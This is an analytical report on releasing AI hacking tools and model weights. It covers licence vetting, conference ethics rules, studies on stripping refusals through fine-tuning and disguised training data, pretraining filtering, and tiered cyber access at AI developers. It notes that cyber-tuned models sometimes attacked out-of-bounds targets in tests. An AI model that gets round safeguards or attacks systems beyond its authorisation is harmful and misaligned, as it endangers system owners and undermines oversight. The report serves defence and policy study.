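Cobalt Strike, which involves no AI, is the best-documented attempt to sell a hacking tool only to trustworthy people. It helps security testers imitate an advanced attacker who has already entered a network. Fortra sells it only to buyers it has vetted. In the United States, a licence bought as part of a bundle starts at $3,540 per user per year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*.

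Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and judges whether the applicant has a plausible use for the tool. It checks export orders against US government lists of prohibited parties. It makes the trial version worse at evading defences. The licensed version marks the files it generates with a customer identifier, which could help trace a leak.

Criminals got the tool anyway by stealing older versions and "cracking" them (removing the licence protection). The UK's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies have been the "go-to" intrusion tool for people building cyberattacks since the mid-2010s. The legal version's training guides and videos made it easy to use, even for criminals with little skill or money. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) connects ransomware families that used cracked copies with more than 68 attacks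 on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Microsoft also saw attackers acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

On 31 March 2023, a US federal court granted a joint request from Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group for permission to work with internet providers to disrupt the servers that criminals were using. In June 2024, after an investigation of more than two and a half years by agencies in seven countries, police targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, they had taken down 593 instances, or 86%.

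The campaign seems to have worked, though it is hard to say how well. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reports an 80% fall over two years in the number of unauthorised copies observed in use. This is the vendor's own figure, and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still ranks Cobalt Strike as the most prominent offensive security tool that year.

The sharpest recorded drop came later, in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which counts the servers that criminals use to control infected machines. Those running Cobalt Strike fell from 3,451 in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, servers running Sliver, a free open-source tool for similar work, rose from 1,904 to 3,008, making Sliver the most common tool in the count. Spamhaus doesn't say whether the takedowns caused the drop, attackers changed tools,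 or both. Even if every added Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike one, that would explain only about 47% of the drop. But some attackers may have moved to tools that Spamhaus doesn't track, so the rest isn't necessarily a reduction in attacks.

Vetting did have some value. Criminals were mostly limited to older versions, and Fortra kept changing the software to defeat their cracking methods. An AI harness would be harder to protect this way. A few hundred lines of readable Python have no meaningful licence protection, and anyone can find and delete a customer identifier in the code. The university group also has no legal department to spend years pursuing leaked copies.

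A developer can reduce leaks by approving fewer people. MDSec, which sells an attack tool called Nighthawk, requires customers to buy at least three licences and refuses individuals, contractors and one-person teams. It says this makes vetting much easier. It also considers trial copies that run on the applicant's own machines one of the most likely sources of leaks. The drawback of its policy is that it excludes many honest testers for being small.

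### Licences that forbid misuse

Fortra's licence agreement already requires customers to use Cobalt Strike ethically. The people running cracked copies never agreed to it, and a gang willing to extort a hospital won't be deterred by a breach of contract. Enforcing a licence also requires identifying the violator, and Microsoft did not know exactly who the criminals were when it announced the court action. Happe and colleagues likewise argue that voluntary codes of conduct can't constrain people who already reject the field's ethics.

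A restrictive licence is a little more useful against the companies whose servers criminals rent than against the criminals themselves. Microsoft and Fortra included copyright claims in their case, and hosting companies often respond to court orders and takedown notices. A developer who publishes a harness under a permissive open-source licence gives up most of this leverage, because the licence lets anyone copy and change the code. Terms that forbid misuse may also influence a cautious company or student, but they are a poor reason to publish something that would otherwise be too dangerous.

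### What security conferences ask of authors

Academic researchers usually publish a tool with a paper, so the conferences that accept such papers could influence how researchers release their tools. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six leading security conferences. In the table, "conditional" includes rules that apply only to some papers and rules that only encourage authors to comply.

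| Conference | Titled ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule |
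| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS describe their ethics requirements in only a sentence or two, so authors have little guidance.

USENIX has the most demanding rules. Authors must consider everyone the research or its publication might affect, and list the harms they have reduced and those they haven't. They must justify doing the research and publishing it as two separate decisions. USENIX tells them not to start from the decision they want and then look for arguments to support it, and says the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. Approval from a university ethics board isn't enough, because these boards often know little about computer security. In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX says reviewers will judge the implications of the research as well as its conduct.

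But USENIX's open science policy requires authors to share their code and data when they submit a paper, or explain why they can't. One acceptable reason is that attackers could use the method before defences are in place. If authors do share their files, acceptance depends on those files staying public. A group that submits its harness and later wants to take it down may have to give up the paper, so it should decide on the form of release before submitting.

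Happe and Cito combine the conferences' rules with some additions of their own into a checklist for papers on offensive agents:

1. Include a titled ethics section.
2. Identify several groups that the work affects, and say how.
3. Weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain the decision to continue and publish.
4. Reduce the harms or list the ones that remain, both in the lab and after release.
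5. Describe concrete ways that criminals could misuse the tool.
6. Explain how better models could change the analysis.
7. Consult an ethics board if the experiment involves people or other people's systems, or if the agent reaches its target over the public internet.
8. Report new flaws to the software's vendor, and ways around a model's safeguards to the model's provider.
9. Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the tool.

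Their additions include the sixth item, the public internet condition in the seventh, and the reports to model providers in the eighth.

The university group could satisfy nearly all of the conferences' rules with a thorough, honest statement and still publish everything, including the harness, for anyone to use. In a page, the group would name researchers, defenders, criminals and small companies as affected groups, admit that criminals might run the harness against those companies, record this as an unmitigated harm, and conclude that the benefits are greater. The experiment used an isolated network and no human participants, so it wouldn't normally need an ethics review. The agent found no new flaws, so the group has nothing to report to a vendor.

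Happe and Cito expect this to happen often, and want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and help for defenders. Their own checklist covers defenders but has no separate item on release conditions. It would be stronger with a tenth item on who can get the tool, in what form, and why the authors rejected the next more restrictive option.

Reviewers could still reject the group's paper if they found its reasoning poor, so the rules have some force. But rejection often comes too late. USENIX lets authors post their papers online during review, and nothing stops them from posting the code as well, so strangers may already have copies by the time a reviewer objects.

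### The dispute over open publication

Supporters of open publication argue that it gives more defenders access to good tools, and that scientists can check one another's work only if they can see it. These arguments favour somewhat different forms of release.

Researchers often argue for wider access. In Happe and Cito's audit, 39 of the 54 papers justified their work by the shortage of security testers or the need to make testing more widely available. Vetting tends to favour large organisations (Nighthawk, for example, has a minimum order), while a free public harness has no such barrier. But a small company that can't afford a tester may also have nobody who can run a harness safely or fix what it finds. A hosted service might help that company more, and would be less useful to criminals.

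Scientific checking requires the full code, but few people need to have it. Reviewers and a few competing laboratories can repeat an experiment with vetted copies. But a developer who chooses its own checkers can leave out its critics, so someone independent should decide who gets a copy. Vetting also makes it harder for unknown researchers to build on the work, which is a loss in a field where many useful results come from small groups.

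Opponents reply that publication gives criminals ready-made attack tools. In *From Defense to Offense*, Hilt and Zahravi describe attackers who use security testing tools from GitHub unchanged, and others who use the code as a template and add their own features. The hacking group APT41, for example, used a public tool to send commands to infected machines through Google Sheets and Google Drive. In Spamhaus' figures for early 2026, testing tools such as Sliver and Cobalt Strike account for more than a third of the criminal control servers linked to the 20 most common types of malware.

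These figures show that criminals like such tools, but not how many attacks happen because the tools were published. Programs built for covert remote control account for an even larger share, so a criminal without Sliver would have plenty of alternatives. Publication can also help defenders recognise an attack. Hilt and Zahravi note that security software often detects well-known public tools, which is why attackers disguise them.

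Publishing a tool's code probably does less to help defenders detect it when the tool is an AI agent. A conventional tool leaves similar traces each time it runs, so defenders who study the code know what to look for. An agent can choose different commands on every run, and its habits may change when a user swaps the model. Zhuo and colleagues expect defences that rely on the traces of known attacks to be less effective for this reason. Defenders can still use a published harness to learn, for example, how to set traps that waste an agent's time, but it probably won't give them a reliable signature.

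The case for open release is strongest when a harness adds little to what is already public, because researchers gain a common tool and criminals gain hardly anything. If the harness performs much better than public alternatives using the same model, vetted copies or a hosted service can preserve much of the scientific benefit at a lower risk. When test results are unclear, the developer should start with the more restrictive form. Defenders go without the tool in the meantime, but the developer can still publish the code later.

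## Publishing model weights

A company that hosts a model can limit what people do with a published harness, but nobody can once the weights are public. The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working, and Zhuo and colleagues point out that the developer has no effective way to update the safeguards in those copies. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month later, every copy will still have it. The developer also has no usage logs, so it may know how often people downloaded the file but can't see what they do with it.

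Hosted models often run alongside a safeguard classifier, a separate automated filter that blocks or reroutes dangerous requests. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out, so any protection has to be part of the weights before publication.

### How well trained refusals last

Trained refusals are part of the weights, but other people can easily remove them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use for crime.

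For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74. Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, but in preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores reached 0.88 and 0.93.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, has weakened refusals even when the examples were harmless. A company that adapts an open model to its own work may therefore remove some of the safeguards without meaning to.

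Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already public, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights should judge the model as if it never refused anything.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text that a model first learns from. If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals won't give users that knowledge. Someone would have to teach it to the model, which takes suitable material and computing time.

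In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to keep knowledge of weapons-relevant biology out of the models, and tested for it with questions harmless enough to publish. Their filter searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The simplest version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

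The filtered models did no better than chance on the weapons-related questions when they couldn't compare the answer options, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added defences but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

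How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker lacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one fine-tuning run of this size costs about $50. Suitable text may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that their dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suspect that a dangerous dataset would be even harder to produce. If so, most of the protection comes from the scarcity of suitable text.

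Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering in a case where the excluded material isn't scarce. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effects of a mutation. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers concluded that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and they withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code.

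### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents is crude, because an article about a war may contain a paragraph on treating wounds. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since the models they had the resources to train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing.

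They also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure, so it is hard to say how large document filtering's advantage is.

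Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence to document filtering. Every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
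|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression had little effect on general text, though it made the largest model somewhat worse at biology. Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold across these model sizes, which is promising. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen books' worth of text, and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Even when the suppressed model matched the unfiltered one on medical text, it still answered medical questions less well, so this measure may understate the protection. In a longer attack, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered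 one, but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered one.

A filtered model can also use dangerous material that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by combining filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. None of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous text in the prompt. The researchers point out that a person who can find the text may not need the model, but this is less reassuring if the model can explain the text or act on it.

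### Biology and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is precise knowledge of this kind. A model can't easily work out from general principles which mutation made a particular virus spread through the air.

Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI systems attack computers mainly by reasoning about how software works and writing code, so removing examples of attacks leaves most of the ability in place. A filter strong enough to remove that ability would also have to remove much of the programming material that makes the model useful. An agent can also look up a tool's manual or the description of a known flaw while it works.

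OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, supports this view. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) looked at why the larger model failed hacking tasks. The model misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and few of its failures came from a lack of security knowledge. If that is typical, the model will get better at hacking whenever developers make agents better at long tasks of any kind.

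Filtering training data has to be thorough, even in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced this way.

Happe and colleagues note that biological laboratories are expensive to set up, which limits abuse, whereas someone who wants to attack computers can start with an off-the-shelf model at very little cost. An imperfect filter may therefore still be worth having in biology, where it is not the only barrier.

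### Making weights hard to retrain

Some developers try to make a model resist later modification without impairing its useful abilities. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retested earlier defences on a model with 8 billion parameters in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing earns about 25%, nine defended versions initially scored between 20% and 34%. With the fastest settings, all nine scored above 60% after an average of 20 to 66 training steps.

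Hossain and colleagues got similar results with defences meant to stop people from removing a model's refusals. A method called TAR lowered one model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from 45% to about 18%, a loss few developers would accept.

Rosati and colleagues also explain mathematically why a family of defences is weak. During fine-tuning, each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the model's errors on the new examples. The more sharply that direction changes over short distances, a property measured by L, the smaller the steps must be to avoid overshooting. The largest safe step is about 1/L, and the best methods of this kind need a number of steps that grows roughly with the square root of L. To make fine-tuning 100 times slower, a defender would therefore have to increase L about 10,000-fold.

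Rosati and colleagues designed a way to increase L without changing the model's answers. Applying it to the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. It slows down people who fine-tune the model without knowing about the defence. But the researchers also proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore the normal speed, with extra work that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences, including their own. Such a defence could still keep an honest company from removing safeguards by accident.

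The proof doesn't cover every possible defence, so somebody may find a better one, but it would need outside testing before anyone relied on it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams break the best ones in several hundred.

### Offering hosted access first

Before publishing the weights, a developer can let people use the model on its servers for a while. During that time, it can see which requests its filters block, how users get around them, and whether anyone attempts real attacks. If it finds a serious problem, it can withdraw the model. However, users who need their own copy have to wait, and the period must be long enough for problems to appear.

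*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights does not address the main weakness. Many companies also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, and researchers have used fine-tuning to remove refusals from both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2. Customers can sometimes disguise harmful training data so that the host's checks don't catch it.

This is a good reason for hosts to be careful about whom they sell fine-tuning to, but a weaker one for publishing weights. A host keeps the modified model on its own servers, so it can retest the model, monitor its use and delete it. It can also use defences that work during or after fine-tuning, which don't help once third parties do the training themselves.

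Developers may eventually be able to offer two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on confining a dangerous ability to a small part of the weights during training. A developer could delete that part from the published version and host the complete model for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider filters the training data and gives trusted users access to a separate database of the sensitive material.

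### Fine-tuning for misuse before release

Since other people will modify a published model, its developer can modify it before release to see how dangerous it becomes. Wallace and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods, which are probably better than most attackers'.

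They first trained the model to comply with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an environment with security tools.

The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained model scored slightly higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on one benchmark and lower on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

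Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any attacks on simulated networks without hints from the researchers. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker who searches for flaws in a private copy of software could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

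OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They used a simple harness and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave no extra training to the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. All the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

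A worst-case test also goes out of date, because attackers can retrain an old copy of the model with newer methods or put it in a better harness. Until recently, AI penetration testing required the most capable hosted models, but Happe and colleagues cite research in which small local models achieved competitive results. The gpt-oss tests therefore can't establish how dangerous gpt-oss is now, and they are an even poorer guide to open models released in 2026.

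Each new model needs its own test. A useful report would give the attacker's assumed budget, the data and harness, the scores before and after fine-tuning, and the scores of the best open models after similar fine-tuning. Outsiders can run part of this test once the weights are public, as the Virginia group did with Kimi K2.5. But that group tested only one setup, not the worst case, and tests run after release come too late to affect the decision to publish.

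### The dispute over open weights

A defender who has the weights doesn't need a company's permission to use the model, which is why Hugging Face could continue its July investigation after a hosted model blocked its requests. Local models also protect privacy, because the records of a break-in may contain passwords and customers' personal details, which a hospital or bank may be unable to send to another company.

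Researchers need weights too, since nearly everything known about whether safeguards survive tampering comes from people who could modify a model freely. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study and attack them, but withheld the text they had filtered out.

Open weights also limit the power of the few companies that would otherwise decide who may use advanced AI for security work. Happe and colleagues report that in May 2026, American companies accounted for over 52% and Chinese companies for more than 35% of the total on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. These figures leave out people who get access directly from the companies, but they suggest that two countries' laws and business interests could largely determine what defenders elsewhere may do.

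The main argument for withholding weights is that releasing them too early is irreversible and harms people other than the developer, such as the owners of attacked systems. A developer that has kept a model hosted for too long can still publish the weights later. Vetted researchers can also do much of their work through hosted access, especially if the host lets them fine-tune the model.

Hosted access does not adequately address the arguments about independence and privacy. But defenders who need a local model often don't need the most capable one, and open models tend to catch up before long. This is a reason to publish models that are no better at attacking than existing open models, and to host more capable ones first.

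Supporters of open weights should become more cautious if a worst-case test shows that a model can carry out attacks no public model can, or if investigators find many attackers turning to local models after hosts close their accounts. Supporters of restriction should reconsider if outside teams with large budgets, good data and full knowledge of a built-in defence repeatedly fail to undo it, or if defenders with open models fix flaws faster than attackers with the same models exploit them. For hacking, comparing the speed of defenders and attackers is probably more useful than testing built-in defences, because such a defence would have to block attacks without removing the programming skill that defenders need.

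## Access tiers: who gets which capabilities

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can sort its users into access tiers. For example, it might refuse a request for attack code from a member of the public but fulfill the same request from an approved security team.

### Structured access

The idea behind tiers comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Earlier discussion of release was mostly about information, such as whether to publish a model's code and weights. Shevlane also treats an AI system as a tool that people can use without having a copy. The developer then has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are much easier when the system runs on the developer's servers than when it runs on a user's computer.

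A single set of restrictions works badly in cybersecurity because honest and criminal users send the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may maintain the code, or may have stolen it and want a way into the company that runs it. A filter based only on the request can't stop the thief without also refusing the maintainer. Knowing who is asking gives the developer another basis for deciding whether to allow the request. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April, OpenAI was focusing less on limiting what its models do and more on checking who uses them.

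A developer can also limit what the system outputs. Anthropic, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. In its Claude Security product, a customer picks code for Mythos 5 to scan in the background and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos for an attack. This probably lowers the risk, but a list of flaws in someone else's software is useful to an attacker, so a lot depends on how well Anthropic can tell whose code it is scanning.

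OpenAI and Anthropic both run tiers for security work. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and since August it has offered two tiers under the name Daybreak: Blue for defence and Red for offensive work. Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most hacking work, while Mythos is for approved users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Google's similar scheme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber safeguards (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

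### Sorting tasks and setting permissions

Before deciding which customers get access, a developer should rank the tasks people might want help with by the harm they could do in the wrong hands. Explaining how to fix a known flaw ranks low. Writing a program that exploits the flaw on a test machine ranks higher. Running that program against a live server ranks higher still, because a mistake, or a lie about having permission, would hurt someone. Tests on power grids rank highest.

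Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this order. Its *Cyber Verification Program* requires no approval to review code, patch known problems or sort through security alerts. Defense Access adds work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access covers running authorised penetration tests and writing attack tools. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as aircraft controls and transfers between banks, and for research into the most severe techniques.

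Ranking tasks also limits how much an organization's reputation affects its access. A power company that only defends its own network belongs in the Defense tier, and Anthropic warns such companies that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for the Specialized tier.

Some uses should stay forbidden in every tier. Anthropic's list of these includes extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server so that nobody else can use it. The approval also covers only hacking, so a security team in the highest tier still faces the ordinary safeguards when it asks about biology.

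The developer must decide whether approved users may work for other people, since a vetted firm could resell its access to strangers. By default, Anthropic's customers may test only their own systems, except when they hunt for bugs independently under a bounty programme's rules. A firm that wants to serve clients needs further approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may not send prompts or see raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

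### Proof of identity and purpose

Identity is the easier part to check. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Purpose is harder to verify, because a criminal can also describe a penetration test. Anthropic therefore asks Red Team applicants for a record of penetration testing. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public CVE list. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry,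 and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

These requirements are sensible, but some will weaken with time. AI models now find hundreds of flaws, so a recent credit for reporting one is weaker evidence of a firm's skill or seriousness than it was in 2024. A patient criminal could register a company, use an open-weight model to find a flaw, report it and apply a year later, though that would still take much more effort than downloading Hermes.

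None of this evidence shows that a particular target has agreed to a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but it has to rely on their answer. The AWS penetration-testing agent checks domain ownership before it starts. This would be harder for a company that hosts only a model, because the harness runs on the user's machine and the company sees only the text sent to and from the model. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says wider access depends on more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

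### Securing and watching accounts

Approved accounts are worth stealing, so they need stronger security than ordinary subscriptions. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. The user needs this small device to log in, and it doesn't work on a fake login page, so it blocks the most common way of stealing passwords.

Programs usually log in with an API key, a secret string that they send with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it. Anthropic makes Defense customers replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. Requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber from a customer's software must come from approved networks by default, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, so a stolen key is of little use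 elsewhere.

Shared accounts are probably a more common problem. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier, all from the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default user limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

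Anthropic takes the customer's word on many of the other requirements. Red Team applicants attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Anthropic can verify some settings in its own console, such as whether API keys are off, but it can't confirm whether a firm in another country checked a new employee's references.

Anthropic also requires enrolled customers to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default a person must be able to review what the automated monitors flag. Organisations with an exemption may use the program for internal work without data retention. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a bank, for example, may not be able to leave records of its weaknesses on another company's servers. But if an exempt organisation's account is stolen, investigators will have much less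 evidence. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, which seems a reasonable compromise if Anthropic can still access the data when something goes wrong.

### Adjusting the filters

A safeguard classifier may block a request to an OpenAI model, or the model may refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the classifier block, but the model may still refuse. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

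OpenAI published an example in May, when it still had three levels of access. A user asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asked the model to run a command on a live target. The Trusted Access version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for the highest level, wrote the code and demonstrated it by breaking into a test service. Nothing in the request showed that the user owned the target.

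Three months later, OpenAI measured the difference on a larger set of requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits, getting past logins and gaining administrator powers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of Blue and Red, gives the share that each model completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
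| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference in this test, because the model itself refused nearly everything. Blue must therefore be useful mainly for milder work, such as analysing malware, which the test didn't cover. Each version's refusal rate on ordinary defensive requests would be more helpful, since most applicants will send those. The test also measures whether a model responds, not whether its exploit works.

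With a compliance rate of 95%, GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals give very little protection to a target who hasn't consented. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that gets around password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber of the four versions complied. In February, OpenAI had given stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that its models learn to refuse. A tester may well need such a program, but once someone has Red access, OpenAI relies almost entirely on its vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse.

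A higher tier isn't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were shorter. Most defenders would lose little by staying in Blue, and OpenAI recommends that they start there.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a hard task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. According to Riley, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an unauthorised target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none when GPT-6 Cyber was given safety instructions. This is a large improvement in preventing accidents, but it does much less to prevent misuse, because a dishonest customer can list someone else's server as an authorised target.

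### Withdrawing access

The developer should decide in advance which conduct will end a user's access, who makes that decision, and how quickly. Otherwise it will have to invent a policy when it finds a large customer doing something alarming. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Users can be removed specifically for serving clients without approval. Broad discretion lets a company act fast, but it leaves honest users unsure how close they are to losing access.

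Automatically removing every user a monitor flags would be a mistake. Suppose 10,000 people have approved access and 10 of them intend harm. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the honest users, about 100 people. Removing everyone flagged would cut off about 11 honest defenders for each attacker.

Better vetting raises the share of flagged users who are honest. If only one harmful user gets through, the monitor still flags about 100 honest ones, and the staff who review the flags will spend most of their time clearing them. They may start to clear everyone, much as people approve an agent's commands without reading them. A developer can reduce the problem by pausing the riskiest activity during review or moving the user down a tier, and by permanently removing users only after an investigation.

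### The two systems side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | General models with filters | Fable, Opus and Sonnet models that block most hacking work |
| Defensive work | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Penetration testing and attack tools | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access |
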